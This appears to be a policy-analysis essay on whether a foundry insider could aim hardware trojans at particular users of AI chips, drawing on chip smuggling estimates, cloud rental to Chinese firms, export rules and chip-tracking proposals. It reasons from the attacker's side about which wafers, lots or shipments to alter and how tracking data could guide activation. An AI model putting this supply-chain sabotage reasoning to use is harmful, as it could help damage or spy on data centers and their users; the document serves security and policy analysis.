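An accident in early 2025 shows where slightly different dies can end up when nobody directs them. Buyers of Nvidia's new GeForce RTX 50 gaming cards found that some lacked part of their ROPs, the circuits that do the last steps in drawing an image. Nvidia told the website Tom's Hardware that the fault affected fewer than 0.5% of cards in three models: the RTX 5090, the 5090D (a version for China) and the 5070 Ti. The affected cards were about 4% slower at graphics on average, and Nvidia said that AI work was unaffected.

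The faulty dies had passed inspection. Morales's *Nvidia explains the missing ROPs* lists affected cards from Zotac, MSI and Gigabyte, as well as Nvidia's own Founders Edition. The cards used two die designs, and at least one model was made for a separate export market. Nvidia said it had corrected the "production anomaly" and told customers to ask the board makers for replacements.

This was a quality problem, not sabotage, and binning is supposed to catch this kind of fault. A tester who doesn't notice that a specified block is missing is unlikely to notice a small extra circuit that does nothing during the test. The way the cards spread also matters for aiming a trojan, because one in those dies would have reached customers of several brands in more than one market. Buyers began to find the fault within about a month of the first cards going on sale, using free software that shows how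 many ROPs a card has, but that software wouldn't show a trojan.

Data center chips from the same lot may scatter less than gaming chips, which go through many board makers to individual customers. One AI company can order tens of thousands of GPUs at a time, and the 1,575 dies in a perfect lot would fill fewer than 200 eight-GPU servers, so a single large order could include the whole lot. If the lot stayed together, an attacker would get high coverage of some cluster, but not necessarily the intended one.

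### Custom chips

The foundry has a much better clue with a custom chip, because the design itself indicates the owner. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, and the chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical layout and orders the chips from TSMC. Although the orders come from Broadcom, anyone at the foundry who recognizes the design knows that it is Google's, without having to trace lots, bins or export variants.

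TPUs ship in large enough numbers to be an attractive target. Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to that of 2 million Nvidia H100s, because the newer TPUs are more powerful. Epoch AI found that Google had more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

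When only one company uses a chip, selective and fleet-wide implants are nearly the same. The attacker can use one set of masks to put the trojan in every copy, without splitting the production run, and all the copies go to the victim.

The TPU is becoming a less clear example, however, as more of the chips go to companies other than Google. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* mentions growing shipments of Ironwood, a recent TPU, for Anthropic. Anthropic also expects to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Parekh's *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first major cloud company other than Google to offer them. Google also rents out its own TPUs,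 so a chip in a Google data center may be running someone else's workload.

How much these wider sales reduce the attacker's precision depends on whom the attacker wants to hit. TPUs at Oracle are spillover if the target is Google alone. But if a foreign state is targeting the American AI industry as a whole, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Oracle are all targets, and the wider sales may even help it reach more of the industry. Broadcom also makes custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, and those designs are probably still a fairly good guide to who will first own the chips.

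### When the foundry has the wrong name

All of this assumes that the company that orders a chip will be the one using it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI accelerators, and found a die made by TSMC, which US sanctions barred from supplying Huawei. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a much less prominent Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped its shipments to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei, but the US Commerce Department added Sophgo to its trade blacklist in January 2025.

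Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made close to three million dies matching Sophgo's design, and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. TSMC had a strong legal interest in knowing whom it was supplying, and it had the complete layout, the order history and the customer's account of what the chip was for. It still didn't find out until outsiders had opened a finished product.

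A foundry insider who chose his victims from the order book would have made the same mistake. He would have left those dies unmodified if he was targeting Huawei, and put his trojan into Huawei's accelerators if he was targeting Sophgo.

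## Do smuggling, resale and cloud rental spoil the aim?

Smuggling, resale and cloud rental all weaken the link between the company that orders a chip and the people who use it. Even if an attacker knew who had ordered every chip, the target would get some clean chips through channels the attacker hadn't tampered with, which lowers coverage. Some altered chips would also reach bystanders, which raises spillover.

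Suppose the target orders four chips and the attacker alters all of them, so coverage is 100% and spillover is zero. The target then sells one and buys two clean chips from a smuggler. Although the attacker was right about every order, coverage drops to 60% because only three of the target's five chips are altered, and spillover rises to 25% because one of the four altered chips now belongs to someone else.

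Most of the evidence concerns China, because US export controls have created a large smuggling trade there and several groups have tried to measure it.

### The size of the smuggling trade

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly what the American AI company xAI had at the time.

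Sales of smuggled chips aren't publicly reported, so Epoch separately estimated the flow of chips at two stages. The first is diversion, when a chip leaves the legitimate supply chain, and the second is when someone passes it on to a user in China. Epoch expected the two estimates to be about equal, since a smuggled chip has to go through both stages.

To estimate diversion, they added up allegations in indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived in China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Their central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of diversion is detected. This gave a median of 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

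The resale estimate is the number of dealers in China's gray market multiplied by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers. The model uses a range of 38 to 150 for 2024, with typical sales per seller of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Including users who arrange their own imports, the median estimate was 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

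Both calculations are Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain quantity, compute the total, and repeat this many times to show how much the totals vary. Epoch then took weighted averages of draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The researchers note that averaging narrows the final interval. This would be fully justified if the errors in the two estimates were independent, but both rely on some of the same news investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published interval.

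*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. This is fairly close to Epoch's result but isn't an independent check on it, because both draw on a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from the study, and Epoch based part of its resale model on it.

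A single case can also change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors announced charges connected with the server maker Supermicro.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The alleged diversions connected with Supermicro and with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. The two cases have very different legal statuses.

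In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial has been postponed from November to March 2027 (Ron Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

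Sun's plea is strong evidence that a smuggling scheme existed, but it doesn't establish the scheme's size. Prosecutors have given a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth of servers reached China. They also say most of the scheme's servers ended up there, so Epoch AI assumed a total of between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

According to the paperwork, the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say it had no capacity to store or use so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. An attacker who wanted to reach Chinese users and relied on order records would not have altered these chips. Patel also describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another man removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on dummy servers to fool inspectors. An attacker tracking altered chips by serial number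 might have ended up tracking the dummies.

The brokers, however, presumably knew where the servers were going. An attacker with an informant among them would have had better information than Nvidia, and could have targeted Chinese customers by targeting orders from the buyer in Southeast Asia. He would still have needed a stock of altered chips and an accomplice who could get them into the right servers. Even if he had managed this for every server in the case, those servers would have made up less than 8% of China's computing power, based on Epoch's estimate of 141,000 H100-equivalents.

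The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. Epoch cites a Bloomberg investigation that found the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 or so (37%) are, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. The official notice refers to a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added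 to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (Faisal, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, 2026). After the listing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore is continuing its own investigation (The News International, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, 2026).

If the missing GPUs did go to China, an attacker who had altered all of Megaspeed's chips to sabotage its data centers in Malaysia would have had a spillover of 37%. The diversion would have mattered much less to an attacker who wanted to reach Chinese AI companies. Megaspeed rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, so many of the chips that stayed in place were probably being used by Chinese customers too.

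Singapore is also prosecuting a separate, smaller case. On November 13, 2026, it charged a fifth person, a company director who faces 41 charges over alleged fraud in the purchase of 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight GPUs, as AI servers often do, the 917 servers would contain about 7,300 chips.

### Who buys a smuggled chip?

Chips under US export controls can be resold openly in China, because Chinese law doesn't forbid their sale. The news reports that Epoch AI collected describe many sellers handling a few dozen chips a month. One vendor said that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. A broker arranged a $120 million order, which Epoch counts as 2,400 chips, for a company that makes electrical appliances.

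An attacker who wanted to sabotage a Chinese military laboratory would have gained nothing by altering the appliance maker's chips. He could perhaps have predicted that a certain smuggler's chips would reach China, but he could hardly have known which of William's customers would get them. A trojan aimed at the whole country is easier to place, because the attacker might accept hitting the appliance company too.

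### What a trojan in the H20 would have covered

The H20, Nvidia's chip for China, seems the obvious chip to alter for an attacker who wants to reach only that country. If he had put a trojan in every H20, and all of them had gone to China and stayed there, there would have been no spillover.

His coverage would have been poor, however. Epoch puts the H20s that China imported before the US halted exports in April 2025 at about 220,000 H100-equivalents. To find China's total, one can start from Epoch's remark that the alleged diversions, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025. That puts the legal and domestic supply at about 1.2 million. If *s* is the amount smuggled, also in millions of H100-equivalents, the coverage of a trojan found only in H20s is

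coverage = 0.22 / (1.2 + *s*).

With Epoch's median for *s*, the total is nearly 1.9 million and the coverage is about 12%.

| Smuggled by the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Total in China | Coverage of a trojan in every H20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 18% |
| 290,000 (low estimate) | 1.5 million | 15% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 12% |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 2.8 million | 8% |

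Even with no smuggling, as in the hypothetical first row, the attacker would have missed more than four fifths of China's computing power, so smuggling isn't the main reason for the low coverage. The main reason is that China makes so many AI chips of its own. ChinaTalk estimates domestic chips at 904,000 H100-equivalents and legal imports at 460,000. Its figures also give 12% coverage, but many of them come from Epoch, so the agreement is mainly a check on the arithmetic.

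These figures describe the end of 2025. The H20's share has probably fallen since then, as Chinese companies have continued to buy other chips.

The H20's share also depends on the unit of measurement. H100-equivalents count a chip's 8-bit calculations per second, which is where the H20 is weakest. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 has unusually fast memory and is arguably better than the H100 at serving a finished model to its users. China bought about 1.5 million H20s. If each one counted as a full H100 for this work, and every other chip kept its usual rating, H20s would make up nearly half of the total. This is only a rough adjustment, because the other chips would need new ratings too. Still, a trojan in the H20s might have suited an attacker who wanted to spy on chatbots, though it would have been much less useful for disrupting the training of new models.

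Each smuggled Nvidia chip lowers the share of China's computing power covered by a trojan confined to H20s, but raises the share covered by a trojan in every Nvidia AI chip. The H800 and H20 share a die with the H100 and H200, which smugglers have also brought into China. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that altering every copy of that die would have covered about a quarter of the computing power in China, even without counting chips smuggled in 2025. A trojan in every AI chip Nvidia has sold since 2020 would have covered about half, assuming that all the smuggled chips were Nvidia's, but it would also have put altered chips in data centers all over the world.

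### Renting a chip in another country

The calculation so far covers only chips that are physically in China. Chinese companies also rent computing power from data centers abroad, and a rented chip, its owner and its user can be in three different countries.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can reach about 1.03 million H100-equivalents through cloud rental, with an interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate for any other source, including China's own chipmakers, but it is also the figure ChinaTalk trusts least. The simulation behind it combines known and suspected clusters in Southeast Asia, Europe and the United States with an allowance for undiscovered rentals.

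*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. King based the low figure on rentals that journalists and companies have reported, and thinks the true amount is probably close to it if those reports are accurate. The high figure is the most that Chinese companies could conceivably rent, and isn't evidence that they rent anything like that much. King calculated it by taking the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting those that went to China, those owned by companies that don't rent out chips, and those set aside for the leading American AI developers.

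If ChinaTalk's median is right, China's total rises to about 2.8 million, and the coverage of a trojan in every H20 falls to 8%. A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also arrives at about 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI services would need. The article acknowledges a good deal of guesswork and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The two writers didn't compare numbers until they had finished.

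The known cases are large. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that has used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

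A larger deal than Tencent's involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* relays a Wall Street Journal account of a planned $2.5 billion cluster in Malaysia. Aolani Cloud would own and run it, using hardware from the server builder Aivres. Epoch's study names Aivres as one of Megaspeed's suppliers too. An accomplice at Aivres could perhaps have told Aolani's orders from Megaspeed's, but would have needed to know about the two companies' rental contracts to tell which machines ByteDance would use.

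Chips abroad may matter to an attacker out of proportion to their number. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant data centers for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending signals to and from China. This objection seems weak, because most traffic during training is between chips in the same data center, and a delay of a fraction of a second in sending instructions from China would make little difference. If Tan is right, an attacker who wanted to corrupt China's best models during training would have to alter chips bound for Malaysia, because altering only those bound for China would miss most of the chips used to train these models.

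### The landlord and the next tenant

Suppose the attacker knows about ByteDance's plans and puts a trojan in all 36,000 of the chips meant for Malaysia. These are the machines ByteDance intends to use, but Aolani owns them. If the trojan destroys the chips, ByteDance loses some work and has to find other computers, while Aolani loses hardware worth up to $2.5 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware when the plan became known. The attack could easily ruin Aolani and might do less lasting damage to ByteDance.

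A trojan that only corrupts results would be less dramatic, but it could still affect unintended victims. If a tenant complains about errors, the provider may move it to other machines, send the suspect chips back for repair, or rent them to a less demanding customer. ByteDance would then be using clean chips, and the altered ones would be with another customer or a repair engineer.

Rental also makes it unclear what spillover means. If it counts owners, an attack on ByteDance through Aolani's cluster has a spillover of 100% from the first day. If it counts users, the spillover is zero while ByteDance is the only tenant, and rises to 100% if another company replaces it, even if no chip moves. An attacker who wants to steal a tenant's secrets would count users, but should also consider the owner, who can open the machines.

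The same provider may also have tenants on both sides of a political rivalry. ChinaTalk's largest single uncertainty is a cluster in Malaysia that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Chips ordered by Oracle could therefore be for ByteDance or OpenAI. The delivery address would be a better guide to who will use the chips than the buyer's name, if Oracle didn't later change how it used the site.

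Tenants can also switch to other chips. Chinese developers have been looking into renting Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* (2026). If they switch, a trojan in the Blackwell chips they used will still be there when the next customer rents them.

A long contract for a whole cluster ties a cloud tenant to particular machines almost as firmly as ownership would, so an attacker who knew about the contract before the chips were delivered could target that tenant fairly well. Tan notes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, which may be most of a chip's useful life. A tenant would also struggle to find another cluster of 36,000 chips at short notice. Customers who rent a few servers by the hour are harder to target because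 they may be on different machines every day.

### A new rule and an unfinished bill

These rentals were outside US export controls until November 2026, so Tan could call them "perfectly legal" in May of that year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives this regulatory history.

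That description became out of date on November 19, 2026, when a new rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries, or to those companies' subsidiaries. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

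The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure for chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. All the rentals described above are well over it.

| Tenant | Rented chips | Approximate H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
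| INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia | 5,750 | about 8 |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider | 37,500 | about 50 |
| ByteDance | 36,000 B200s in Malaysia (planned) | 90,000 | about 120 |

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that don't may face restrictions on future shipments. It is too early to know how many licenses BIS will grant. If it refuses most of them, many Chinese tenants may have to leave at about the same time, and the providers will look for new customers for the same chips. An attacker who had aimed at those tenants would then lose his coverage and have a great deal of spillover to the new customers.

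A Chinese company could also rent from many unconnected data centers and stay below the BIS threshold at each, because BIS adds together the capacity of data centers only when they work as a single unit. Tan mentions that companies can divide large training jobs among several clusters to hide how much computing power they are using. A tenant spread across many sites would be much harder to hit with a selective implant than one with a single large cluster in Malaysia.

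Congress hasn't finished its own attempt to control rentals. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote use of computing power, including in data centers inside the United States. BIS has little authority over those data centers because a sale from one American company to another isn't an export. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In mid-November, ABC News still reported only that the bill had passed the House. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

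Even without the bill, the new BIS rule may let an attacker find out more. ABC News reports that overseas data centers serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users. An attacker who obtained those records could link a Chinese tenant to a particular building in Malaysia, but would still have to find out, before the chips left the factory, which ones were going there.

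## Would tracking chips make targeted tampering easier?

Tracking a chip does little to help someone alter it at the foundry, because tracking starts after the circuit is finished. An attacker who learns in June that a GPU is in Malaysia is too late to change the masks used to make it in January. The attacker could still use the information to decide which altered chips to activate, or to guess who will buy the next generation.

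### What a chip can prove about itself

A die gets a unique identity during testing, when manufacturers typically write a serial number and a secret cryptographic key into its fuses. From then on, the tester and the designer can tell that die from other dies, but the number isn't linked to a buyer until someone enters it on an order.

Attestation lets a chip prove its identity over a network. A server sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the server checks the signature. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes a proposal by Representative Bill Foster to have data centers confirm in this way that their chips are present. A chip can also sign a report on its firmware, so the operator can see whether someone has replaced the firmware. Neither check would expose a foundry trojan, since a chip with an altered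 circuit can hold a genuine key and run approved firmware.

A ping-based check adds a rough location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within *t* milliseconds is at most 100*t* km away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away. Its owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make the signal travel faster.

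The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Hong Kong and Shenzhen are about that far apart. The method also can't show who is using a chip, and a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake a permitted location.

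On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far, which is less than 4% of the number of H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in roughly one year, by Epoch AI's estimates. Voltgrid News reports that only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs support the attestation that Fleet Intelligence relies on, and that Nvidia hasn't given a date for the new requirement.

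### Which information comes early enough?

| Information | When it becomes available | Who has it first | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and customer lists | Sometimes before the wafers are finished | Nvidia and its direct customers | Might guide selective insertion |
| Chip identity | During testing | The tester and Nvidia | Helps keep track of chips already altered |
| Delivery records | At shipment | Sellers and server makers | Might guide a swap of finished parts |
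| Attestation and pings | Once the chip is running | The data center's operator and whoever runs the servers | Might guide activation |

Only the information in the first row could help a foundry insider decide which wafers to alter, and Nvidia has begun to collect more of that kind of information. According to a report relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), neoclouds must now name their customers and say how much capacity each needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. A spy who copied those lists could learn the likely users of a rented cluster before its chips were made, but would still need to know which wafers Nvidia would use to fill the order. The lists can also go out of date, because Nvidia may take the chips back if the neocloud's data center is late.

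Information that arrives after delivery can't change coverage or spillover for the chips already delivered, but it might help the attacker target later shipments. If tracking showed that one distributor's chips kept turning up in the same country, the attacker could focus on that distributor's next order. Such records would be most useful for targeting customers who buy regularly through the same channels, and least useful for targeting smugglers, who have strong reasons to change channels.

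### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

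The mechanism need not be part of the chip. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows it to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the approved destination. An earlier draft on file with the House Rules Committee also lists ping-based checks and periodic certifications by American companies that they still control their chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, reads the committee's text as letting the Commerce Department choose among about four such options, any one of which would be enough.

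The first version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), released by Rep. Huizenga's office in May 2025, was stricter. It would have required chips to be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms within 180 days of enactment. The committee's text uses "secured by" instead and allows a year. Commerce would also have a year to write a rule on reporting chips whose location the mechanism can't confirm and any evidence of tampering with the mechanism.

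Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. Commerce would have two years to assess them and, if it chose to require them, up to two more years to do so. A bill enacted this month might therefore not lead to new security hardware until the end of 2030. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the government's own spending at about $12 million through 2031.

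A provision that gets less attention may be the most useful to an attacker. Rehman notes that it would allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it would help with enforcement and perhaps with verifying future treaties. But a spy who stole it could look up which customers had a given model of chip and where, without having to combine sales records from many companies. The spy would still get this information too late to alter those chips.

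On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defense authorization bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 5, the act is not yet law, but it probably will be, because Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than half a century.

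### Can Nvidia do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They had never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

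Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, so his word alone isn't enough. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would make neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence, which suggests that tracking is feasible. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* also cites a 2025 Reuters report that Alphabet tracks its own TPUs in a similar way. The association's objection is more convincing for older chips without attestation and for owners who are determined to cheat.

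Critics also object that the tracking system would itself be a security risk. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which a researcher found a major flaw. The comparison fits a compulsory circuit or firmware feature much better than a warehouse audit. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the 2025 text also said that nothing in it should be read as requiring a kill switch. Foster's next planned bill comes closer to a kill switch. It would require an advanced GPU to have a license to operate, and the license would be verified before the chip could connect.

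### China's suspicion of the H20

At the end of July 2025, two and a half months after the act was introduced, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20. The agency said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology," as quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). The agency demanded that Nvidia explain the alleged backdoors and provide documents.

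Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or kill switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that they shouldn't have any either, and he too brought up the Clipper chip. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* suggests he was writing at least as much for American legislators as for Beijing.

No public evidence supported the accusation, and the regulator didn't name its experts. It may have meant people like Foster. According to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, he had said that spring that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts confirmed this to Reuters. If the regulator did mean them, they had been describing what Nvidia could do with known features, which is different from finding a hidden one. Paul Triolo, a China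 technology analyst, was also skeptical because the announcement gave so little detail.

China had plenty of H20s to examine for proof. If all of them had carried the same extra circuit, a laboratory that could recognize it would have needed to take apart only one chip. Failing to find a circuit wouldn't have cleared Nvidia completely, because firmware can also report a chip's location or shut it down.

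Suspicion of the H20 is understandable even without evidence. A product sold in only one country is an obvious place for a trojan aimed at that country. Chinese buyers also knew that Nvidia had limited the chip to satisfy a rival government, and they could not easily check that it had made no other changes. These grounds for suspicion would apply equally to a chip that nobody had tampered with. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to make the accusation whether or not it believed it.

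The H20 probably uses H100 dies, which is some evidence against a trojan in its silicon, because a circuit hidden in those dies would also have gone to American data centers. A backdoor only in the H20 would more likely have been in the firmware, the packaging or the board.

A Chinese buyer has less reason to worry about design-stage tampering in a chip that Nvidia sells worldwide, such as the H200, because American companies have the same chip. But licensed H200s had to pass through the United States on their way to China, which gave American officials a chance to access shipments they knew were for Chinese customers.

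### Choosing a crate

US officials have already singled out shipments of AI chips, though for a different purpose. In August 2025, Reuters reported that they had secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments under investigation, and only in those, because they thought the chips might be diverted to China. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, relays that the shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. Some trackers were as big as a smartphone and others much smaller, and officials typically hid them in the packaging.

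A shipment is much easier to single out than a die. It has a seller, a declared buyer and a route, and an official can open one crate without touching the rest. On the wafer, the same chips had only a lot number and a position, and perhaps no buyer. The officials also did not need to involve TSMC or falsify factory records.

But someone who can open a crate to hide a tracker can't add a trojan by changing the circuitry of a finished chip. They could still tamper with a board or its firmware, or replace a processor with one altered in advance. The work also grows with the number of machines. A cluster of 36,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, would mean opening 4,500 servers. And the officials were using trackers because they didn't know where the shipments would end up, so they could choose a specific crate without knowing who would use its contents.

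### What a buyer can do

A buyer who fears selective tampering can try to keep the factory from knowing which chips will go to that buyer. The simplest way is to buy anonymously through an intermediary. This could work for a small government laboratory, but an order for tens of thousands of GPUs is hard to hide. The buyer also has to trust the intermediary, and may have to pay a markup and do without direct support from Nvidia.

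Anonymous purchase conflicts with export enforcement, because an unnamed buyer behind a middleman looks just like a smuggler. Nvidia's demand for customer lists makes buying anonymously even harder. As a compromise, the buyer could give its name to Nvidia's compliance staff and BIS, but not to the foundry, packager or server maker. That wouldn't help a buyer worried about the US government or about spies inside Nvidia.

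Under random allocation, customers could order under their own names, but someone outside the factory would decide by lottery, after packaging, which chips each customer got. Suppose a run contains *n* chips, the attacker alters *m* of them, and the target buys *t* and has no others. On average, *mt*/*n* altered chips reach the target, so expected coverage is *m*/*n* and expected spillover is 1 − *t*/*n*. If the target buys 10,000 chips out of 100,000 and the attacker alters the 10,000 he expects it to get, the lottery cuts his coverage from 100% to about 10% and raises his spillover from zero to about 90%.

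This defends well against an attacker who wants to shut down a whole cluster, but poorly against a spy who needs only a few chips in the right place. If the spy altered just one wafer of 63 dies, about six would reach the target on average, and the chance that none did would be about 0.1%.

It also matters whether the lottery assigns whole lots or mixes the chips first. The table is for an attacker who has altered one lot of 1,575 chips in the same run of 100,000.

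| How the target gets its 10,000 chips | Chance of getting any altered ones | Altered chips if it gets any |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows which lots it will get | 100% | 1,575 |
| Whole lots at random | about 10% | 1,575 |
| Individual chips at random from mixed lots | almost 100% | about 158 |

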